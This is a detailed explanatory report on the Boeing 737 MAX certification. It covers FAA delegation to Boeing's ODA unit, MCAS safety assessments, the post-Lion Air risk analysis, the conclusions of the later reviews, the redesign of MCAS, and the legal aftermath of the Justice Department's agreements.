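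Relatives of the victims had meanwhile asked the court to set aside the 2021 agreement because the department had negotiated it without consulting them. In February 2023 the trial court ruled that the department had violated their rights under the Crime Victims' Rights Act, but it left the agreement in place. It attributed the violation to the department's mistaken legal view that the people killed in the crashes did not count as victims of the alleged crime, rather than to bad faith.

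In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud, which exposed the company to prosecution again. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the deal failed when Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve it, according to Fortune (2025).

The Department of Justice reached a different agreement with Boeing, a non-prosecution agreement, on 29 May 2025 and asked the court to dismiss the charge. Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion. Fortune reports that this sum covers fines, compensation for the families and spending on safety and quality, although the Fifth Circuit loosely describes all of it as fines. Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant and would not have an independent monitor. The department argued that a trial verdict might spare Boeing any further punishment.

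O'Connor granted the dismissal on 6 November 2025 despite doubting that the agreement served the public. He wrote that it "fails to secure the necessary accountability", as FlightGlobal reported. But he found that the department had not acted in bad faith and had given adequate reasons.

Some of the families appealed a week later, and the Fifth Circuit rejected their petitions on 31 March 2026. It held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had released the department from it. The judges also found that a video call in May 2025 had met the department's duty to confer with the families about the 2025 agreement. They did not decide whether the dismissal was in the public interest, because the Crime Victims' Rights Act gave them no power to review that question. Under the 2025 agreement, the department can bring the conspiracy charge again if Boeing breaks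 its terms.

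## How certification work was delegated to Boeing

Boeing's safety assessments, which did not cover the redesigned MCAS, needed FAA approval. The FAA at first kept this task for its own staff. Late in the program, it delegated final approval to Boeing, where authorized employees could act on the agency's behalf.

### From individual engineers to a company unit

Federal law (49 U.S.C. 44702(d)) lets the FAA delegate certification work, including the examinations, tests and inspections that a certificate requires, to qualified people outside the government. The FAA remains responsible for finding that the design complies.

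Delegation of certification work to companies dates back to 1956, according to the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2015). The FAA also relied on designated engineering representatives, whom it appointed individually. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants. Each dealt regularly with an FAA contact who oversaw the work.

The FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program in 2005 and in November 2009 required every organization with delegated powers to move to it. The program widened the range of tasks that companies could take on. The FAA now authorizes the company, and an experienced company such as Boeing appoints its own representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 of them. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing managers and advisers stood between these representatives and the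 FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the FAA had to answer.

A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to decide as the FAA would. The engineer thought this check had disappeared. It may never have been very strong, since the FAA seldom removed representatives. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes one case in which more than three years passed between the FAA's first concerns about a representative and the end of the appointment.

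### Which work the FAA kept

The FAA intended ODA for well-understood, low-risk designs, so that its own staff could concentrate on safety-critical and novel ones. Early in the MAX program, FAA safety engineers kept the technical assessments they considered more critical, according to Gates, Miletich and colleagues at the *Seattle Times*. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found it unclear how items were chosen for presentation to the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. Other regulators have published guidelines for this choice, typically based on how critical or novel an item is and on past experience.

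The split of certification work between the FAA and Boeing changed substantially during the program. The table counts certification plans, which set out how a manufacturer will show compliance in a particular area. The figures are the inspector general's, as reported by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

| Date | Plans | Delegated to Boeing | Kept by the FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
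| 2013 | 87 | 28 (32%) | 59 |
| November 2016 | 91 | 79 (87%) | 12 |

The Joint Authorities Technical Review puts the initial share higher, at about 40 percent, but also reports that it grew. A large share was normal for the industry. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The panel found it less usual that the FAA had let Boeing accept certification plans, though it did not examine other companies exhaustively. In those cases, Boeing employees approved, on the FAA's behalf, how Boeing would prove that its design complied.

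FAA specialists told Gates and colleagues that their managers had pressed them to speed up the work while the MAX was nine months behind the A320neo. A former FAA safety engineer recalled being asked, halfway through certification, to reconsider what to delegate: "Management thought we had retained too much at the FAA." One unnamed engineer's memory is limited evidence, but the FAA did reduce the number of plans it retained from 59 to 12.

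Some of that delegation may have been sensible, because the remaining checks can be routine once the FAA and a manufacturer have agreed on an approach. But MCAS became more powerful during the same period, which was a reason for the FAA to get more involved. The Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested that the FAA set criteria for its own involvement and reapply them whenever a design changed.

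### The two assessments that covered MCAS

MCAS ran in the flight control computers and moved the stabilizer, so two of Boeing's safety assessments covered it, one for each system. The FAA initially kept the authority to approve both. According to an Insurance Journal (2020) article on the inspector general's first MAX report, it handed final approval to Boeing late in the certification process. The assessments reached the FAA in November 2016 and January 2017. The agency therefore probably delegated approval of the stabilizer assessment in late 2016 and of the flight-computer assessment in January 2017, less than two months before it certified the aircraft.

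By then the FAA had also delegated to Boeing the certification plans for flight controls and the stabilizer, which covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

FAA pilots had been flying with the redesigned MCAS since the summer of 2016. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined what three parts of the FAA knew.

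| FAA office | Its part in certifying the MAX | When it learned of the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle Aircraft Certification Office | Test pilots who checked how the aircraft handled | During the 2016 flight tests |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Engineers who certified Boeing's designs and oversaw its representatives | After the Lion Air crash |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Pilot training | After the Lion Air crash |

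The FAA's oversight office had delegated the MCAS work to Boeing, so the engineers responsible for judging whether the delegation was wise did not know, at either handover, how much the function had changed. The FAA's test pilots knew but did not tell the other offices.

The inspector general's June 2020 report supports this account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for pilot training said they did not. After two crashes, FAA staff had an obvious reason to say they had not known, and Boeing maintains that it briefed the agency repeatedly. But Boeing had not updated the certification plans, so an engineer who relied on them would have missed the redesign.

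The inspector general's second report, published in February 2021, explains why so few people at the FAA had looked for MCAS. According to The Columbian, the inspector general found that the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes from earlier models, and Boeing had not listed MCAS among them. Boeing's classification of its own changes therefore also influenced delegation, because an agency that saw nothing unusual in MCAS had little reason to handle the approval itself.

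The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. That is plausible, but it might not have been enough for the FAA to keep the two assessments rather than delegate them, because both described MCAS before the redesign made it more powerful. An FAA engineer who read them carefully might still have questioned the single sensor or asked a test pilot how the system behaved.

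Some of Boeing's Authorized Representatives, by contrast, had the requirement sheets with the new 2.5-degree limit. Delegation thus gave the decision to an organization that had information the FAA lacked. The FAA relied on Boeing's representatives to use that information as FAA engineers would have.

### One office with two jobs

The FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office, near Boeing's factories in the Seattle area, had to certify whatever the FAA had not delegated and supervise the 1,500 representatives who handled the rest. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 45 people in the office, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five airliner programs, some of them new engineers with little experience of airworthiness work.

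Other counts differ slightly. The inspector general's June 2020 report gives 42 employees, including 23 engineers and three inspectors, and World of Aviation cites 47 from the 2021 report. By the panel's figures, there was one FAA engineer for roughly every 60 representatives. That ratio exaggerates the imbalance on the MAX, because the representatives worked on all of Boeing's airliners and the FAA had test pilots and training specialists in other offices. But the oversight office's engineers also divided their time among those airliners.

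Certification work and oversight competed for the same engineers' time. An engineer with a certification deadline could easily postpone an audit, whereas postponing the certification work might delay an aircraft. Delegating more work made deadlines easier to meet but left more to oversee. It also made oversight harder, because engineers learn a design by working on it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review suspected that the office's engineers had not been involved enough to judge whether parts of the MAX complied with regulations.

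According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, an inspector general's audit in October 2015, before the redesign, found that the FAA had no comprehensive way to determine how many people it needed to oversee companies with delegated powers. FAA inspectors and engineers also lacked the guidance and data to focus on the greatest risks, and many of their findings concerned minor matters such as paperwork errors.

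Three unions representing FAA staff (PASS, NATCA and AFSCME) made a similar complaint in February 2017, a month before the MAX received its certificate. *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”* objected to a reorganization that would cut the share of certification resources spent on direct involvement from about 40 percent to 15 percent. The FAA planned to rely more on audits after the fact. The unions argued that these audits were unlikely to find unsafe features, and that it "contradicts human nature" to assume a company with large financial incentives will always judge its own compliance correctly.

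The unions, which have an interest in preserving their members' work, wrote that the office already concentrated on meeting Boeing's certification needs and devoted few resources to oversight. The reorganization itself took effect in July 2017, too late to influence the MAX's certification.

Four years later, in February 2021, the Department of Transportation OIG reported that the office's engineers still struggled to balance certification with oversight, and that the FAA had not yet adopted a risk-based approach to overseeing companies' delegated work. The FAA agreed to all 14 of the OIG's recommendations. Two remain open, and neither concerns delegation.

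### Pressure on the representatives

Authorized Representatives were supposed to decide as the FAA would, but Boeing paid their salaries and benefits and supervised their work. A representative who delayed a document might be delaying the work of a colleague, or of a manager who could influence the representative's career.

FAA policy required companies to let their representatives work without undue pressure from the rest of the business. But the agency's investigations had found people in Boeing's ODA program representing the company's interests when they should have been representing the FAA's. A settlement that took effect on 1 January 2016 barred the people in the program's top two positions at Boeing from advocating for the company. Boeing paid $12 million under the settlement, which covered several of its aircraft programs and a range of other violations.

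In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived potential undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, who had led the MAX program, told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant issue.

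How far this affected the MAX is uncertain. The Joint Authorities Technical Review heard of signs of undue pressure on representatives working on the aircraft. But the Department of Transportation OIG (2020) described the delegation problems of those years as "not specific to the 737 MAX 8", although they might have affected its certification. The survey covered Boeing's representatives generally, and those who perceived potential pressure did not necessarily approve anything unsafe because of it. No review has identified a representative who approved an MCAS document against their own judgment.

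In November 2018, shortly after the Lion Air crash but for unrelated reasons, the FAA opened a formal compliance action over undue pressure. Boeing asked for three extensions before replying, and the FAA did not accept its reply.

### Why concerns stayed inside Boeing

Representatives raised concerns about MCAS with colleagues. One was the engineer who asked about the single sensor and later about the flight test in which MCAS counteracted the pilot's trim. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that no specific rule required representatives to report such concerns to the FAA. Their formal duty was to judge whether the work they reviewed complied with the regulations, and a design could comply and still be worrying.

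Boeing's procedures also discouraged direct contact with the FAA. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a representative with a question or difficulty first had to try to settle it within Boeing's ODA unit. Boeing's guidelines allowed a representative to approach the FAA directly only on technical matters, and only to better understand a method of compliance the agency had already documented. The representative then had to send the unit a summary of the conversation. An engineer who thought a sensor failure might be dangerous had no obvious way to raise the concern directly with the FAA under these guidelines.

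Most concerns therefore ended when colleagues answered them. Once Boeing staff had decided in June 2016 that the trim problem broke no requirement, a representative had nothing to report. Several representatives also had documents that mentioned a test pilot's slow response in a 2012 simulator run, but no rule required them to report a run that cast doubt on a hazard rating.

The absence of a rule is a weaker explanation for why the FAA was not told about the faulty "AOA DISAGREE" alert. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a representative knew in 2017 that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft but did not tell the FAA. Boeing did not consider the alert critical to safety, but the design certified by the FAA required a working one on every MAX. The fault was therefore a compliance issue, and compliance was the representatives' job. Boeing kept delivering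 aircraft without telling its customers or the FAA about the fault.

At least one representative saw that the FAA was poorly informed. In a February 2016 email, a month before the MCAS redesign, the representative complained that some Boeing groups described their testing and certification plans in great detail while others gave no detail. As a result, the representative wrote, "there is no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting". The representative was also unsure which changes were acceptable once official flight testing had begun, and whether representatives were right to agree to them. The email was about the program in general, but it described much of what later went wrong with MCAS.

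### The case for delegation

A manufacturer's engineers know their product better than a regulator can, and the FAA does not have enough staff to check everything itself. The team that reviewed the revised MAX after the crashes had more than 40 people, almost as many as the FAA's whole Boeing office, which covered every airliner the company made. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose members came from regulators in ten countries and regions, notes that most aviation authorities delegate work to industry, which gives them access to a pool of expertise.

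Defenders of the system also point to its safety record. US airlines had one passenger fatality between 2010 and 2018, while flying more than 10 million flights a year. This is weak evidence for ODA in particular, because most of the airliners in service had been certified before the program was fully in place, and training, maintenance and air traffic control also kept passengers safe. The figure excludes both MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign.

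A decision the FAA keeps for itself can also be unsound. On the MAX, the agency had to decide whether Boeing had done enough to protect the rudder cable from fragments of a broken engine. At least six FAA specialists refused to endorse the proposed way of showing compliance. In January 2017 an expert panel within the agency found that the proposal fell short of the minimum level of safety. FAA managers accepted the design anyway, overruling at least 18 of their staff, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

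But delegation can also remove a useful check. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the committee that a colleague had proposed a steel container for the lithium batteries on Boeing's 787. FAA managers left the decision to Boeing's ODA unit, which concluded that the batteries complied without one. In January 2013, two batteries caught fire or gave off smoke. The FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel container vented to the outside.

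The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety", provided that the FAA is adequately engaged and exercises proper oversight. But it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. By this reasoning, the FAA could have safely delegated 79 of the 91 plans if Boeing had described the redesign fully and the FAA had kept MCAS among the 12 it retained.

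## What the reviews concluded and where they disagree

Before the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the FAA's engineers lacked information about MCAS largely because Boeing's documents had gaps. After the crash, they could ask Boeing directly, and more than four months passed before the second crash. The FAA's actions during those months bear on the main dispute among the later reviews, which is whether the certification process itself was unsound or Boeing and the FAA failed to follow it.

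### The risk analysis after Lion Air

On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive on how crews should respond to a false angle-of-attack reading, warning of "significant altitude loss, and possible impact with terrain" (quoted in a U.S. House of Representatives hearing memo, 2019). The draft had named MCAS, but an FAA manager told engineers to remove the name. Stephen Dickson, later the FAA's administrator, explained that the name was not in the pilots' manuals and might have confused crews who needed to concentrate on recognizing a runaway stabilizer. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the directive left pilots without an adequate understanding of MCAS. In her view, its long list of possible symptoms did not help them identify the failure.

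The FAA saw the directive as a stopgap and had already decided to require a change to MCAS. To judge the risk of flying until that change was made, its engineers used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), an established way of forecasting accidents from a known defect. They prepared the analysis on 3 December, and a review board in the FAA's Seattle certification office considered it on 11 December. The engineers assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to an unwanted MCAS activation. They also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft.

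With the directive in force but MCAS unchanged, they forecast more than 15 fatal crashes, or about one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft.

By rough arithmetic, the forecast crash rate was about 35 times the certification limit for a catastrophic failure, which is one in a billion flight hours. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would fly 432 million hours, and 15 crashes would mean one in about 29 million hours. If one crew in 100 fails to cope, about 1,500 crews would face the failure for 15 aircraft to crash. The FAA had certified the aircraft on the understanding that crews would cope, and a 1 percent failure rate among them was enough to put the design far outside the limit.

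The short-term risk was lower because the fleet was still small and the FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. Even the 387 aircraft in service by March 2019 were only about a twelfth of the projected fleet. At the forecast rate, they would crash about once in 25 years, which means a 2 or 3 percent chance of a crash between December and July. The chance is higher if the FAA assumed that the fleet would grow gradually to 4,800. The low short-term risk may help explain why the FAA let the MAX keep flying, but accepting that risk is hard to reconcile with Dickson's statement to Congress that no number of accidents is acceptable.

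The forecast also depended heavily on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail. The House committee's staff considered this far too optimistic, since one of Boeing's test pilots had reacted too slowly in a simulator. The accident aircraft provided better evidence, because two crews had faced the failure in it on consecutive flights and one had crashed. Neither crew had the directive, so the FAA could reasonably expect others to do better, but perhaps not 50 times better, as the forecast assumed. If one crew in 10 failed, the same arithmetic would give about 150 crashes over the life of the fleet and a more than 20 percent chance of one before July.

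Boeing delivered nearly 150 MAX aircraft between the two crashes. The FAA has not told the committee which senior FAA leaders knew of the forecast. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, said he was familiar with the method but not with the details of this analysis. On 14 February 2019, Bahrami and other FAA officials told the committee's leaders that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

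Dickson testified in December 2019 that the FAA had not known the root cause of the crash when it made its decision. He later said in written answers that the agency had known that a faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down. Indonesia's investigators took a year to explain the accident fully, but the FAA did not need a full explanation to see that the same failure could happen again.

### The draft review of February 2019

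In January 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing began to review the company's submissions on MCAS and its own certification work. In a draft dated 8 February, the office noted that some of the evidence of compliance was missing from the documents listed in the certification plans. Boeing could produce the missing evidence, but some of it was in emails and internal coordination sheets that nobody could have traced from the plans. The reviewers also noted assumptions that Boeing had made and the FAA had accepted. They found no noncompliance and listed the gaps as opportunities for improvement that "do not require corrective action".

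According to the FAA, managers were still reviewing the draft when the Ethiopian crash made it outdated. An employee opened and printed the file the day after the crash, but the agency never issued the review. It refused to give the House committee a copy but let committee staff read the draft remotely in May 2020. The public has therefore had to rely on second-hand accounts, including the inspector general's June 2020 timeline and excerpts chosen by the committee's staff, who were building a case against the FAA.

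Boeing had reached a similar conclusion in its December 2018 presentation to the FAA. It acknowledged that its hazard table still described the preliminary limits on MCAS and did not match the certified design, but maintained that the design change had not required a re-evaluation.

The FAA's training board was more skeptical. On 30 January 2019 Boeing proposed Level A, the lowest level, for training on MCAS. The board's chair replied on 1 March that Level A is appropriate only if flight safety does not suffer when pilots skip the material or forget it, and that Boeing's revised software might not meet this condition. The FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but warned that Boeing was proceeding "at risk". Simulator tests were scheduled for 13 March, and the FAA grounded the aircraft that same day.

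### Four reviews with different tasks

Four major reviews followed in the next 18 months. Three have already come up often: the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the final report by Indonesia's accident investigator (KNKT), and the House committee's staff report. The fourth, *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), came from the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. Elaine Chao, then Secretary of Transportation, commissioned it in April 2019, and it appeared the following January.

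| Review | Members | Task | Access | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, October 2019 | Independent chair and 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities | Check whether the flight controls complied and suggest improvements to certification | Briefings, and two weeks with compliance documents held by Boeing | The Changed Product Rule was followed, but compliance does not ensure safety |
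| KNKT, October 2019 | Indonesian accident investigators, assisted by the NTSB | Explain the Lion Air crash | Flight recorders, maintenance records, simulator tests | Design assumptions, maintenance and the crew's actions all contributed |
| Special Committee, January 2020 | Five aviation and safety experts | Review FAA certification in general and the MAX program as a case | Briefings and interviews | The process was followed and is effective, but needs reform |
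| House committee majority staff, September 2020 | Democratic staff | Investigate the design, development and certification of the MAX | About 600,000 pages of records, two dozen official interviews, whistleblowers | Boeing and the FAA both failed, and the regulatory system is "fundamentally flawed" |

The FAA chartered the Joint Authorities Technical Review but excluded staff who had worked on the MAX. The review's chair, Christopher Hart, had spent 14 years at the FAA but took no pay from the agency for this work. In *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee*, Hart (2019) called the review the first time an aviation regulator had voluntarily asked for an international peer review of its certification process and then published the result. The charter let members make recommendations that their colleagues did not support, and Hart did not measure how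 many agreed. A recommendation in the review may therefore represent the view of the whole panel or of only a few members.

The Special Committee, by contrast, reached consensus on everything it published. It described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory", and its instructions excluded technical evaluation of the aircraft or of the assumptions behind its certification. It could report that Boeing had made assumptions about pilots and that the FAA had accepted them, but it was not supposed to judge whether those assumptions were reasonable at the time. When a reporter asked about possible mistakes in approving the MAX, co-chair Lee Moak said those were for other groups to investigate, according to HeraldNet.

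The House staff had the widest access to Boeing's internal records and the most freedom to assign blame. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) groups the findings under five themes: production pressure, faulty assumptions, a "culture of concealment" at Boeing, conflicts of interest in the delegation system, and Boeing's influence over FAA managers. The staff paid less attention to maintenance and piloting, which KNKT had to examine because it was explaining a particular accident.

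### Was the process followed?

Despite these differences, the reviewers largely agree that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process. The Special Committee found "good faith compliance efforts" by both. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the inspector general agreed in 2021, but blamed gaps in FAA guidance for a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The House staff noted that Boeing and the FAA both called the certification compliant, and argued that this made matters worse, because if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months, the rules needed repair.

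Republicans on the House committee drew a more favorable conclusion. Sam Graves, its senior Republican, said the Special Committee's work "clearly dispels the narrative" that the certification system was broken and needed to be completely rebuilt, according to Air Freight News' *Senators Sam Graves & Garret Graves comment on expert review* (2020). (Despite the headline, both men were House members.) Meanwhile, Peter DeFazio and Rick Larsen, the committee's Democratic leaders, were planning legislation to remove some or all of Boeing's authority to help approve its own aircraft.

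By mid-2020, the Republicans' position had moved closer to that of the technical reviews. In AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, Sam Graves and Garret Graves said the FAA had followed its process at the time, but that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate the assumptions behind their decisions. Few Democrats would have disputed the need for that re-evaluation. The parties differed more about how much of the system to change.

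Boeing defended the process and its design philosophy. On 27 November 2018 its officials met the union representing American Airlines pilots, who complained that nobody had told them about MCAS. One official said no single failure could defeat the system, because Boeing counted the trained pilot as part of it. The official expected a software fix in about six weeks. Later, when DeFazio asked Boeing what it had done to protect future designs, it listed organizational changes, including a safety committee on its board and a new reporting line from engineers to the chief engineer. The House staff doubted that Boeing was willing to admit mistakes in designing the MAX.

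The Special Committee based its favorable verdict partly on the safety of US airlines, whose fatality rate fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. But 1996 was an unusually deadly year, and the 2019 figure leaves out both MAX crashes, as does the record that defenders of delegation cite.

Some of the committee's other findings count against its verdict. Regulations did not require manufacturers to tell the FAA their design assumptions, though manufacturers usually shared the critical ones. The rules also did not require tests of MCAS that combined a mechanical failure with a human one, or an overall assessment of the aircraft's operational risk, which nobody presented. Boeing and the FAA flew the aircraft with MCAS fully working and with it inoperative, but the accident crews faced MCAS working normally on false data. The process has a serious flaw if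 a manufacturer can meet every requirement without anyone properly examining that case.

Still, Boeing and the FAA did not follow the process perfectly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that they had not applied, or had only partly applied, some existing regulations and methods on human factors and system integration. Boeing delivered aircraft without a working alert that the certified design required. The company also accepted responsibility in the criminal case for misleading the FAA's training officials. Such conduct would have undermined a better process too, so the House staff's complaints about concealment do not depend on their criticism of the rules.

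### Would an independent reviewer have decided differently?

If the process was basically sound, an honest reviewer with no stake in the program who applied it should have caught the danger. Suppose such a reviewer had made each of the main decisions about MCAS with full knowledge of the redesign, but still shared Boeing's assumptions that pilots would react within about four seconds, trim fully and follow the runaway-stabilizer checklist if necessary.

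Nobody in the case was quite in this position. The outside panels questioned the assumptions only after two crashes. The FAA, which had its own certification to defend, kept relying on those assumptions after the first crash. The answers below are therefore judgments from indirect evidence.

| Decision | Would the reviewer have rated the change higher? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Probably | Moderate, since outside reviewers disagreed |
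| Severity | Probably not | Fairly strong |
| Updating the safety documents | Probably | Fairly strong for the update, conjecture for its effect on the design |
| Keeping approval at the FAA | Possibly | Mostly conjecture |
| Pilot training | Probably enough to mention MCAS, but not to require a simulator | Moderate |

The shared assumptions about how fast pilots react would not have stopped the reviewer from recognizing MCAS as new, because novelty has little to do with reaction time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought MCAS was new enough to need an issue paper. Yet the Special Committee, also made up of outsiders, repeated Boeing's description of MCAS as an extension of speed trim. It also reproduced a high-level list of changes from Boeing's application, which put MCAS under "system revisions". A reviewer would thus have needed to be independent and also to study what the function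 did. It is unknown whether an issue paper would then have exposed the danger.

The FAA's behavior after Lion Air is the best evidence on severity. In December 2019 House staff asked Bahrami whether what the agency had learned after that crash, including the single sensor, the redesign and the missing risk assessment, had raised serious red flags. "No, it did not", Bahrami replied, explaining that the flight deck's design relied on pilots to intervene. The FAA was hardly neutral, but the answer follows from the assumption that pilots would intervene. After four seconds at low speed, MCAS has moved the stabilizer only 1.1 degrees, and a pilot who then trims fully can manage the problem. A reviewer who believed that crews would do this had good reason to accept a severity rating of "major".

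But the same reviewer might still have demanded a second sensor. Without the disputed credit for rare flight conditions, a single vane was 100 times more likely to fail than the hazardous rating allowed, even if every pilot reacted on time. This is the most plausible way independent review could have prevented the crashes without changing the assumptions about pilots. Review still might not have prevented them, because the FAA's reviewers found no noncompliance in early 2019.

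A reviewer could have noticed, without any theory about pilots, that the safety documents gave a limit of 0.6 degrees while the software allowed 2.5, and could easily have decided to ask Boeing to correct them. The correction would also have reached the FAA's certification engineers, who had not heard about the redesign, according to the inspector general's findings as reported by Courthouse News. It is less clear what the engineers would have done, because even after 189 people had died, the FAA's draft review found gaps in the documentation but did not call for corrective action.

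The case for keeping approval at the FAA is weaker. The Special Committee thought it noteworthy that the agency had retained approval of the flight controls through several years of design review. But the FAA still held that authority when Boeing redesigned MCAS, and its certification engineers did not find out about the change. A reviewer who knew about the redesign might have kept the work at the FAA for longer, but would have had little reason to if they also accepted a rating of "major". The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement would have produced a safer design, but this is an informed opinion that nobody can test.

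The decision on pilot training rested on the same reasoning as the severity rating. Boeing and the FAA expected an MCAS failure to look like a runaway stabilizer, which pilots already trained for, so they saw no need for a new procedure. An independent reviewer who agreed would probably not have required simulator training, but might well have insisted that the manual describe MCAS. Even in March 2019, the training board's chair questioned whether Level A was enough for the revised software but did not ask for more than Level B. A description in the manual might have helped the Lion Air crew, although the Ethiopian Airlines crew had more information and still crashed.

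A reviewer who doubts the assumption about pilots even slightly reaches a different answer. Boeing had rated the malfunction "major", but when the FAA's engineers assumed in the TARAM analysis that one pilot in 100 would fail to handle it, they expected it to destroy 15 aircraft. They did this analysis within five weeks of the Lion Air crash, using a standard method. Boeing or the FAA could have made a similar calculation in 2016, but neither had to, because certification practice left human error out of the probabilities.

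## What the grounding and the later reforms changed

During the 20-month grounding, the FAA stopped relying on pilots to counter MCAS in time. It required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a checklist, so Boeing had to build the protection into the aircraft. In December 2020, weeks after the FAA lifted the grounding, Congress changed the law on how manufacturers report and certify such systems.

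### The new MCAS

Each flight control computer now reads both angle-of-attack vanes. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time with the flaps up, the computer switches off MCAS and speed trim for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The faulty vane was off by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air aircraft and about 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so this check would have disabled MCAS on both.

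When the disagreement is smaller, the readings go through a second filter. The computer takes the two current readings and its previous result, and keeps the middle value. If the previous result was 4 degrees and the vanes now read 4 and 9, the result stays at 4. The result can rise only when both vanes read higher than the previous result, and then only to the lower reading. The FAA describes the filter as protection against a vane whose signal oscillates. By this arithmetic, it also prevents a single vane that reads slightly high from triggering MCAS.

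MCAS can still run on one vane if a computer detects an electrical fault in the other vane's circuit. A false activation would then require the remaining vane to fail on the same flight, which the FAA considers extremely improbable.

Boeing also limited what MCAS can do once it activates. It can make only one nose-down command each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold. The trim switches pause MCAS but no longer reset it. MCAS can't act again until the reading falls well below the threshold, which doesn't happen when a vane is stuck high. The computer also switches MCAS off if the stabilizer moves so far that the pilot might soon be unable to hold the aircraft level with the control column alone.

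A single MCAS activation can still move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, the limit Boeing's program leaders approved in March 2016. Boeing also lowered the minimum speed at which MCAS operates from Mach 0.2 to Mach 0.15. The aircraft can stall at such speeds only when it is very light and at low altitude, where test flights would be unsafe, so Boeing showed compliance by analysis. The FAA accepted the 2.5-degree movement once Boeing had dealt with MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activations.

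The Joint Authorities Technical Review had asked whether MCAS was part of how the aircraft signals a stall. The FAA reports that the aircraft's basic stall characteristics met the rules with MCAS on and with it off. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reached a slightly different conclusion from its own flight tests. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) states that the aircraft needs MCAS to comply fully with the rules on stalls and pitch control, but remains stable and can land safely without it. This finding is hard to reconcile with the House staff's description of the MAX as aerodynamically unstable.

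### What the wider review found

Boeing originally assessed the flight control computers and the stabilizer separately. For the return to service, it added a single safety analysis of the whole speed trim system, including the parts that fed data into MCAS and the parts that MCAS controlled. FAA engineers could then use one document to trace a failure through the system.

The review of this analysis found a second way to lose control of the stabilizer. A very unlikely fault inside a flight control computer could move it, and the pilots would have had to respond quickly. Boeing added a monitor that lets each computer check the other's trim commands and take over if those commands are wrong for a total of one second. At MCAS's trim speed, the stabilizer moves about a quarter of a degree in that time. Airlines can no longer dispatch a MAX with only one of the two computers working.

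The FAA also re-examined the stabilizer's wiring and found that some wires ran so close together that a short circuit might move the stabilizer. The spacing violated a 2007 regulation that applied to the MAX but not to earlier 737s, and Boeing had to reroute wires in 12 areas of the aircraft. EASA thought the original certification should have eliminated this risk. The finding also weakens the case that Boeing and the FAA had simply followed an inadequate process, because here the rule was adequate and they missed the violation.

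Boeing tested the new design on four airline crews in a simulator, giving each at least four of seven failure scenarios. In one, a vane broke off during takeoff. Nobody told the crews what to do, which made the tests more realistic than Boeing's earlier ones with its own test pilots. But four crews are too few to show that failure is rare. Even if one crew in five could not cope with a scenario, there would be a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) that all four would manage it. The small sample would have been a bigger problem for the old design, which depended on a quick response.

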